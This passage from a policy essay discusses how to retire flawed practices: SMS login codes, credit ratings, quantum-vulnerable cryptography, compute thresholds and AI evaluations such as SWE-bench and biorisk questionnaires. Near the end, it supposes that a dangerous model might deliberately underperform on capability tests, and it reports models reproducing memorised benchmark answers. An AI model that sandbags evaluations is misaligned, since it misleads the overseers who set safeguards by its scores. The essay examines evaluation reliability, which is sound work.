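| Persuades the customer to send the money | Does not stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

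Some firms have chosen the option in the middle column. GCash, for example, replaced its texted codes with one-time passwords delivered in its app. This protects against SIM swaps, but a customer can read a code to a caller from an app as easily as from a text. The Philippine circular is aimed at codes that people can share as well as codes that criminals can intercept, so this replacement addresses only one of the two problems.

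Tricking customers into sharing their codes may well account for more fraud than intercepting the codes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Banks Phase Out OTPs Amid Fraud Surge* reports that the chief executive of RAKBank, an Emirati bank, said many scams there work this way. Israeli fraudsters pose as staff of banks and card companies for the same purpose. The Philippine central bank has attributed the vast majority of fraud complaints to compromised codes, as Manila Bulletin reported, but "compromised" covers both interception and persuasion. None of these authorities has published separate figures for the two, so a regulator can't tell how much fraud a given replacement would prevent.

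Approval inside the app makes it harder for a caller to talk a customer into approving a fraudulent payment. The screen can show the shop's name and the amount, so a customer who thinks the caller is cancelling a payment may notice that they are being asked to approve one, though a determined caller will have an explanation ready. Benjamin Ward of the professional services firm Marsh told The National in 2025 that he expected criminals to shift to tricking customers into approving payments in the app and attacking the apps themselves.

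No login method can stop a customer who wants to make the payment, for instance because a fake investment adviser has promised to triple the money. According to police figures, victims in Singapore made the transfer themselves in more than four-fifths of the scams reported in 2024. Other controls can help. The Philippine circular requires larger firms to watch for unusually rapid transfers and for many payments going to a few recipients. It also asks firms to let customers confirm a recipient's identity before sending money, and makes the platforms offer a "money lock" that blocks online transfers from part of a balance. If fraud falls in the Philippines, it will be hard to separate the effect of retiring the codes from the effect of these other controls.

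### What the fraud figures can show so far

No sound before-and-after study of any of these measures appears to exist. NEWSru.co.il reported that Israel has no precise data on the scale of its fraud. The Emirati deadline passed only eight months ago and the Philippine deadline only five months ago, and neither central bank seems to have released figures that separate fraud involving SMS codes from other fraud.

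Singapore has had the longest to collect evidence, but its headline figures do not show whether the phase-out worked. Total scam losses rose from about S$652 million in 2023 to at least S$1.1 billion in 2024. The phase-out began halfway through 2024 and covered only logins, whereas the total includes losses from fake jobs, false investments and a few very large cryptocurrency thefts.

A useful study would count losses separately for each trick, as in the table above, and compare firms that switched with similar firms that had not yet done so. It could compare Philippine firms just above and just below the threshold of 75 million pesos a month, or UAE banks that switched in different months. Both comparisons would exaggerate the benefit if criminals moved from protected firms to unprotected ones, because fraud would rise in one group as it fell in the other. Adding up losses across all firms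 would reveal this, so the central bank needs data from small firms too, including those the order exempts.

Until somebody does this work, the case for retiring SMS codes rests on their known weaknesses and on studies such as Google's comparison of login checks. This is reasonably good evidence that the better methods resist interception and phishing, but it doesn't show how much total losses will fall.

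### Who pays for the fraud that remains

The UAE central bank makes banks cover fraud losses from the old method. In July 2026 it stated that if a fraudster succeeds using an SMS code alone, the bank must refund the full amount once it has verified the customer's report (Al-Minshawi, 2026, *Central Bank Requires Banks to Compensate Victims of OTP-Only Fraud*). OneSpan reports that for online card payments this duty began when the central bank issued the notice, ten months before the final deadline, so banks that were slow to switch were liable for such fraud on those payments from the start.

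The central bank also stressed that the refund duty covers only fraud through a texted code, so customers could bear more losses after the switch even if total fraud falls. Suppose criminals steal $10 million a year through SMS codes, and banks refund all of it. After the switch, they steal $4 million by tricking customers into approving payments in the app, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Fraud has fallen by 60 percent, but customers' own losses have risen from nothing to $4 million, unless banks refund some of it voluntarily or under other rules.

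The wallet cases show how hard banks may argue the point. Customers said they had not consented when a fraudster used their code, but an expert quoted by Al-Minshawi said that banking systems treat an entered code as explicit approval. If banks can argue this about a code that a stranger typed, they can more easily argue it about a customer who pressed "approve" after looking at the amount.

Other countries would treat the same victim differently. In the Philippines, the deputy governor told GMA News that a bank still using old technology when a fraud occurs is presumed negligent and must pay. The circular also makes firms liable if they neglect their other duties, such as monitoring for suspicious transfers, so a victim who approved a payment in an app may still have a claim. India's compensation rule would not normally help the victim, because a payment confirmed with a PIN and an SMS code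 has passed the required checks even if a fraudster talked the customer into revealing both.

The Philippine version seems the best of the three, because a bank cannot escape liability just by changing the login method, so it still has a reason to stop suspicious payments after SMS codes are gone. But someone has to decide in each case whether the bank's monitoring was good enough, which is slower and less certain for the victim than the Emirati refund. A regulator could combine the two by ordering automatic refunds for fraud through the retired practice and making the bank prove that it met its obligations for fraud through the replacement.

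## Keeping the replacement from becoming permanent

In-app approval has replaced SMS codes at Emirati banks. If it weakens too, the central bank may find it just as hard to retire as SMS codes were. This problem is usually called lock-in, which means that a practice is hard to leave because people have built rules, equipment or habits around it.

A retirement order can cause lock-in by naming a single substitute. Firms often want one named so they know what to buy. Suppliers then build for it, inspectors learn to check for it, and few firms buy better methods because those don't satisfy the rule. If the substitute later proves flawed, the rule still requires it, and everyone who has paid for it has a reason to oppose a change. The card industry largely avoided this problem with TLS 1.1, its short-lived replacement, because few sites had chosen it.

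The wording of the order affects how hard the next change will be. A rule can name a method, state an outcome, or point to a list that somebody keeps up to date. American financial regulators used all three when they removed credit ratings from their rules.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a company's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, usually given as a letter grade. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital stockbrokers must hold, and counted only ratings from firms it recognised. Other rules came to rely on ratings in the same way, and by the early 2000s mergers had left only a handful of recognised firms. Investors needed these firms' ratings to comply with the rules, whether or not they found the ratings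 informative.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Because so many rules relied on ratings from the same few firms, those firms' mistakes affected banks, funds and insurers at the same time.

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for references to credit ratings. They then had to remove the references and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate. This was a "stop counting" retirement, since banks and funds could still buy and read ratings.

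| What the rule decides | Old test | New test | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy (2012) | One of the top four grades | The issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay, with a low risk of default | Outcome |
| How much capital a bank holds against packaged loans (2013) | Rating | A formula based on the underlying loans, the share in arrears and who bears losses first | Named method |
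| How much capital a bank holds against foreign government debt (2013) | Rating, under the international rules | Country risk scores from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | List |
| What a money market fund may hold (2015) | One of the top two short-term grades | The fund finds "minimal credit risks" | Outcome |
| Which bonds escape a trading restriction during a sale (2023) | Investment grade | A model puts the chance of default within a year below 0.055 percent | Named method |

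The SEC made the last of these changes thirteen years after the Act, which shows how long it can take to find a substitute. Each type of rule also had its own problem. A small bank can't easily judge whether a distant city has adequate capacity to repay, so it may keep relying on the rating and add a short memo. The capital formula is easy to check, but it may misjudge kinds of loans invented after regulators wrote it.

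The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, found in 2014 that its members had made uneven progress on the change, and it pressed for firms to develop their own ways of assessing credit. In March 2020, the US Federal Reserve went back to using ratings. It limited its emergency programme for buying corporate bonds to companies that the major agencies had recently rated investment grade, presumably because it had no other test it could apply to hundreds of companies within days.

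A similar reform in insurance went wrong. In 2009, state regulators, whom section 939A did not bind, stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital for mortgage securities and hired an investment firm to estimate losses instead. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that the new system removed the buffer against unexpected losses that the old rule had used ratings to set. Insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets.

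Section 939A removed ratings from the rulebooks but did much less to end reliance on them. It did make the next change easier for money market funds, which can now stop using ratings without a rule amendment.

### The timetable for RSA and elliptic curves

The move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, is a much larger retirement. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, now more common on the web, relies on a related problem. A large quantum computer could solve both problems.

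NIST will deprecate these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, as EconoTimes reported. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the 2030 date applies to every approved key size. NIST had planned to disallow the shorter keys in 2031, but Moody and colleagues proposed only deprecating them in their 2024 draft. Under the old plan, an organisation might have had to switch to longer RSA keys and then abandon RSA within a few years.

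The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, requires the most sensitive federal systems to move sooner. They must use post-quantum methods for setting up keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Keys come first because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough, while a login signature only has to resist forgery when someone checks it.

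Moody and colleagues use an inequality known as Mosca's theorem to work out when to start migrating. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years the migration will take, and *Z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old method. If *X* + *Y* is greater than *Z*, some of the data will be exposed. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and expects such a quantum computer in 15. The last records it sends under the old method will be readable for the last 13 of those 20 years.

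Eight years may be optimistic, since NIST notes that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). EconoTimes reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 agencies in October 2026 and found that none had fully addressed three basic practices for preparing.

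### The lattice attack of November 2026

Two of the three post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024, ML-KEM for setting up keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy with a good description of the grid but seems extremely hard with a bad one, so the owner keeps the good description secret and publishes the bad one. Both standards use grids with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes them faster and their keys smaller but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

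On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published a quantum attack that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters because of how the computation it requires grows with *n*, the size of each structured block in the grid. For a fixed number of blocks, the computation grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, far slower than exponential growth. If we ignore the constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*^(log *n*) from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas 2^*n* goes from 2^256 to 2^512.

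The constants protect the current standards. The panel estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation, but still far more than anyone can perform. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the attack's slower growth with *n* does not directly reduce the computation needed to attack the larger versions.

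CIRG expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods. A quantum computer big enough to run the attack could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort, so waiting would leave data protected by the weaker methods. The panel also advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, and urges NIST to standardise methods based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

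This advice is sound, and the comparison with SHA-1 supports it. Wang's 2005 attack greatly reduced the computation needed to find SHA-1 collisions, whereas the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones. The new attack justifies preparing an alternative to ML-KEM while continuing to install it for now. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own result. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes the company as being "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run".

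On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, but told organisations to speed up. It also called for new projections that account for how quickly AI is improving the tools for analysing cryptography.

### The call to accelerate

By then the US government had another reason to hurry. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three federal bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies named no methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved their migrations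 up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders cannot weigh evidence they haven't seen, which normally counts against acting on it. Here, most organisations already had to take the recommended step, so the secret evidence affects only when they take it. An order to drop a method that nobody had planned to leave would be harder to justify.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets encryption rules for classified and military networks, told the people who run and supply those networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, but its guidance begins with an inventory of the cryptography in use. In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton sees a "strange tension" between the two. An agency has to find its encryption before it can replace it, although an inventory alone achieves less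 than "immediately" implies.

The NSA also requires new acquisitions for these networks to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, chiefly the lattice-based ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This stops agencies from buying more equipment that only supports RSA, but it could leave them with equipment limited to lattice-based methods. Otto reports that the NSA's advisory gives as much weight to whether buyers can replace a method as to how strong the method is. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

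A method is much easier to drop before anyone depends on it. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, and its designers had weeks to check the mathematics in private before the attack became public, then withdrew the scheme 17 hours after it did. No user had to change anything, but if NIST had already approved HAWK and told agencies to buy it, withdrawing it would have taken years.

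### Agility and hybrids

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms "while preserving security and ongoing operations". In practice, a programmer writes software that requests "the current signature method" from a shared library instead of calling RSA by name. A network protocol includes a label identifying the method in use and leaves room for longer keys. A common elliptic-curve public key takes 32 bytes, while one for the middle version of ML-KEM takes 1,184, so a device that sets aside only 32 bytes for a key will need a redesign.

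Some devices cannot be fully agile. Moody and colleagues give the example of equipment that checks the signature on its software updates with code that nobody can change after manufacture. Its maker has to choose a signature method that will outlast the device.

Agility can also weaken security. An agile system often supports several methods at once, so an attacker may be able to force it to fall back to the weakest, as happened with TLS. Removing an old method therefore has to be as easy as adding a new one. A buyer can test this before paying by asking the supplier to switch a method off and show that everything still works.

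A hybrid combines two methods so that the result is safe if either one is. To set up a key, two computers run an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange, each of which gives them a shared secret, and derive the working key from both secrets. Hybrid signatures give the same protection only if the recipient requires both signatures to be valid.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone breaks elliptic curves while the data is still sensitive, and a 2 percent chance that someone breaks ML-KEM. If the two are independent, a hybrid of both methods fails 0.4 percent of the time. But anyone who could run November's quantum attack on lattices could also break elliptic curves, so the hybrid adds no protection against that attack. It does help if someone finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, or a programming mistake in the new software. Protection against quantum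 attacks on lattices requires pairing ML-KEM with a different post-quantum method, which is why CIRG recommends hybrids with "different mathematical foundations". In March 2025, NIST chose a candidate for this role called HQC, a key-setup method that relies on error-correcting codes.

Moody and colleagues warn that hybrids add complexity and cost, and that users will probably have to switch again later, to post-quantum methods alone. The second switch should be fairly easy, since it only removes a component.

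A vaguely worded ban can rule out hybrids by accident. When NIST said in a draft that it would disallow elliptic curves after 2035, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein pointed out that readers would disagree about whether this also covered hybrids containing them (Bernstein (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). Ivezic reports that the final version confirms a way for products with hybrid key exchange to pass federal validation. An order that retires a practice should specify whether it bans the practice outright or only relying on it alone.

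### Compute thresholds in AI law

Several lawmakers have decided which AI models a safety law covers by counting the arithmetic operations used to train each model. The count is a stand-in for ability, on the theory that models trained with more computation can do more, including more dangerous things.

| Law | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million a year | The legislature amends it, after yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology that begins by 1 January 2027 |
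| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations, with a similar revenue test | The legislature amends it, as it did before the act took effect |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission amends it by a delegated act, unless Parliament or the member states object |

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If Kaplan counts operations as California does, including fine-tuning and later training, these models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still a frontier developer, and must publish a safety framework, as long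 as it has trained at least one model above that threshold. But for most of its releases, it would not have to publish the report required with each new frontier model.

Better training methods will widen this gap. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take about 7 × 10^25 in the second, which is below the American thresholds. By the fourth year it would take about 7 × 10^24, below the European one.

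There are still good reasons to count operations. A developer can do it before training starts, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the planned running time. With 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in 290. A test of dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model. Counting also takes little work, needs no agreement about what counts as dangerous, and spares almost every small company, since a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour for each chip. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

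Outsiders can't count the computation nearly as accurately. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator would therefore need to rely on the developer's figure or have the power to inspect its records.

The best course is to keep the compute threshold and supplement it. Compute is a reasonable way to identify in advance developers that deserve attention, but a low count no longer shows that a model is harmless. European law already lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users, and lets a developer above the line argue that its model is an exception. California and New York could add a second trigger, such as a model matching one the law already covers on agreed tests, so that meeting either trigger would bring a developer under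 the law.

Cutting the American threshold to 10^25 would be simpler and would probably cover many of the missing models again. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the main duties. But the legislature would soon have to cut the threshold again, and each cut would cover more models that nobody is worried about.

Replacing computation with a single measure of ability would risk locking in that measure instead. Kaplan argues that one candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He works for a company that the rule would bind, so he has an interest in the answer, but a developer would have a reason to game any single number that decided its legal duties.

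### Methods, outcomes and lists

| The rule | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Names a method or a number | Firms know what to do, and inspectors can check it | It stays in force after the evidence changes, and it shuts out better methods |
| States an outcome | Any method that works can qualify | Nobody may know that a firm has failed until the harm occurs, and firms fall back on familiar tools |
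| Points to an updatable list | The keeper can change the method without a new law | The keeper may be slow, short of staff or open to lobbying |

Outcome rules work best where failures are frequent and soon visible. A bank that must refund fraud losses learns within weeks whether its login method works, and can change it without permission. Outcome rules work badly for encryption, because someone who breaks it in secret has a strong reason to keep quiet. They also work badly for rare disasters, because years without a disaster are little evidence that a practice is safe.

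The White House order on cryptography requires agencies to use post-quantum methods from NIST's approved list, but does not specifically require ML-KEM. If NIST withdrew ML-KEM and approved another method, the order would still apply unchanged and agencies would still have a deadline.

That flexibility depends on NIST, which has to approve the methods and run the programme that validates products using them. Staff losses at NIST have hurt the programme, and one official told CyberScoop that its progress had come "in spite of the loss". The executive order tells NIST to speed up validation, but only if funds are available. A legislature that relies on a list should pay for its upkeep as part of the cost of the law.

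A list of approved methods with only one entry is hardly better than a rule that names a method. When Moody and colleagues wrote their 2024 draft, ML-KEM was the only approved post-quantum method for setting up keys with public-key cryptography. For signatures, agencies could already choose between lattice-based methods and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. A regulator should aim for at least two approved methods that are unlikely to fail together, and accept that the second may be slower.

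Lists also give officials power to change firms' duties without a vote. The European approach limits this power by letting elected bodies block a change. Firms can also fairly ask for published reasons and advance notice, except in emergencies.

Each entry on a list should have a review date, so that somebody has to look at the evidence even when nothing has gone wrong. If the list's keeper misses the date, the entry should become deprecated and closed to new systems, but not disallowed. An automatic ban would punish firms for the keeper's delay, and would leave them with no lawful method if the banned one was the only one approved.

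## Testing AI evaluations and safeguards against the same questions

AI developers have started to retire some of their own tests and safeguards without being ordered to. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

The test mattered for safety as well as for marketing. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI tracks coding progress as part of this framework, so a faulty coding test could lead it to misjudge which safeguards a model needs.

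The questions that applied to SHA-1 also apply to AI evaluations and safeguards: whether anyone has demonstrated the failure, which use the practice fails for, whether the failure is getting worse, and whether a working substitute exists.

### What the audit of SWE-bench Verified found

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, where a programmer has since fixed the bug. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own repair. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the repair, which tests for whether the repair broke anything else. The model solves the task only if its repair passes every test.

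The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and many of its tasks were unfair. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 of them each reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores then climbed quickly at first, but in the six months before OpenAI dropped the test, the best score rose only from 74.9 percent to 80.9 percent. The company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the test.

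OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4 percent of the tasks had material flaws. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the checks accepted only one way of writing the repair. One task failed any repair that did not include a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the checks covered features that the task description left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the checks covered three. Another 5.1 percent had other faults.

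The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the test. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and models fail unfair tasks more often than fair ones. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4 percent of the full test. The true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are flawed. Even 16.4 percent is well above the 5 to 10 percent that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, still lists results but now labels the test "Flawed".

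If nobody could honestly solve those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the record. The test was therefore close to saturation, where models score so near a test's ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The second fault was contamination, meaning that a model's training data contained test questions or answers. OpenAI noticed it when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one task included details from the project's later release notes that pointed to an unstated requirement. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months.

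OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 might have revealed the answers in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this in the most serious cases. In its published account, OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered, so the effect on scores is uncertain.

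Unfair checks lower a model's score, while remembered answers raise it. Both errors matter equally to someone choosing a coding assistant, but for a safety framework, underestimating a model is worse because the developer may then apply weaker safeguards than the model needs. The audit does not show which fault has the larger effect, so a regulator should not accept the score as evidence that a frontier model is above or below a threshold. The test may still be good enough for comparing weaker models that score far below the ceiling.

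### The replacement failed too

OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, four and a half months after making it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent. Unlike the figure for SWE-bench Verified, this estimate covers the whole public set, although it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

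The best model scored 80.3 percent, which means it passed 587 tasks. The public set has only 531 sound tasks by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers', so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the second. Lax checks that let an incomplete repair pass partly explain this, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. To pass the other broken tasks, the model had to guess an unstated requirement or already have the answer.

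The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The company had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction.

OpenAI could have foreseen part of this. Both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified take their tasks from the histories of software projects, and the checks in those histories were never meant to grade other people's solutions. A substitute built the same way is likely to have the same faults. OpenAI checked the new test for contamination before recommending it, and found less than in the old one, but audited the tasks only afterwards. If a regulator had made February's advice mandatory, every developer would have had to use a test in which about 30 percent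 of the tasks were broken.

In July OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new tests specifically for AI models, but it did not name another replacement. In February it had pointed to its own GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. This keeps the answers out of training data and avoids rigid automatic checks, but it costs much more.

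### Whether a developer gains from retiring a test

A developer that retires a test may be dropping one on which a rival leads. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at 80.9 percent. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE. That put Codex ahead of one version of Anthropic's coding agent, which scored 73, but behind another, which took first place with 77.

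This is a good reason to check OpenAI's evidence, but the evidence holds up fairly well. The tasks are public, so anyone can confirm that a bug report doesn't mention the function its checks require. OpenAI reported contamination in its own model as well as its rivals'. Artificial Analysis, which does not make the models it ranks, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. OpenAI also had to withdraw its own recommendation, which doesn't make it look good.

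Self-interest is more likely to affect which tests a developer audits. A company that audits only the tests on which it trails will leave the tests that make it look good in use, even if every audit it publishes is honest. No rule required OpenAI to audit its other tests or follow any of the published criteria for deprecating benchmarks. A regulator could reduce the problem by having someone who doesn't sell models audit all the tests used for the same purpose.

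A developer wants its model to score high on coding tests but low on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons, because a low score on those can spare it the cost of extra safeguards. It would gain most by retiring the tests that make its model look dangerous, so a regulator should give the closest scrutiny to proposals to retire them.

### Biology tests that nearly every model passes

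Helping an untrained person make a biological weapon is one of the abilities that developers most hope to rule out. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their tests for this ability. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, appeared to have published nothing. The others relied heavily on questionnaires that a computer can mark, which made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

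Three questionnaires were the most common. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy consists of textbook-style multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench covers general laboratory work, and in one part the model must spot errors that the test's designers inserted into published procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, and virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, models had largely saturated the first two tests and outscored the virologists on the third, though higher scores on it were still possible. Models have improved a great deal in the eighteen months since, so they may have saturated the third as well.

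Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a questionnaire is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. A model needs basic knowledge of viruses to give useful help with making one, but a model with that knowledge may still fail to get a beginner through months of practical work. While models scored badly, developers could use the questionnaires to argue that a model was safe because it was incompetent. Once nearly every new model scores well, developers can no longer make that argument, even if their model is safe.

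To see how much a regulator can learn from each result, suppose the regulator starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could give a beginner real help. In the first two rows of the table, a model that could give such help scores high 99 percent of the time. The rows differ in how often a harmless model also scores high.

| Situation | Harmless models that score high | Chance the model is dangerous after a low score | Chance after a high score |
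|---|---|---|---|
| Before saturation | 20% | 0.5% | 68% |
| After saturation | 95% | 8% | 31% |
| After saturation, and 5% of dangerous models score low | 95% | 30% | 30% |

After saturation, a high score barely changes the regulator's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous. A low score still cuts that estimate from 30 percent to 8 percent, but few new models will get one. A low score stops being informative if as few as 5 percent of dangerous models score low, which could happen because the testers made little effort to draw out the model's ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. A developer who relies on a low score should therefore have to show how hard its testers tried.

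*Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes sceptics' complaint that a model's high marks in biology only show that it can repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. Researchers can run a harder test, a controlled trial in which one group of people has the model and another has only the internet, and compare how well the groups do at a related but harmless task. If both groups do equally well, the model has added nothing.

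Trials also have problems. Anthropic ran one for its model Claude Opus 4 in which participants wrote plans, and the group with only the internet scored 25 percent. The company said that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125 percent, and that Anthropic had not explained whether its scale went that high. Written trials also cannot test manual skill or access to equipment, which many sceptics consider the real obstacles. A trial in a working laboratory tests manual skill, but it may exaggerate the danger by giving participants the equipment. It may also understate the danger, because real attackers could spend longer and try harder than volunteers. Such trials are too expensive to repeat for every model, so Ho and Berg suggest running them at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

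*The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* argues that policymakers should not mandate assessments that lack "theoretical validity or methodological rigor". This is a sound objection to requiring the questionnaires. But if a regulator dropped them without replacing them, a developer could release a model just because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. A better rule would stop developers from using the questionnaires as proof of safety but still require some proof. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. Ho and Berg judged the decision largely justified, although they did not think the tests were strong evidence that the model could help amateurs.

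### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are standard tests that many developers run to compare results. Safety benchmarks usually measure how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or gives biased answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched the main machine learning, language and fairness conferences and a preprint library for papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They recorded what each benchmark measured and how, and a second author checked each entry. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks and added 50 more to make sure.

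| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only for risks that are already well understood | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on a pass or fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single exchanges with the model | 143 | 68% |
| Distinguishes between more and less severe harm | 36 | 17% |

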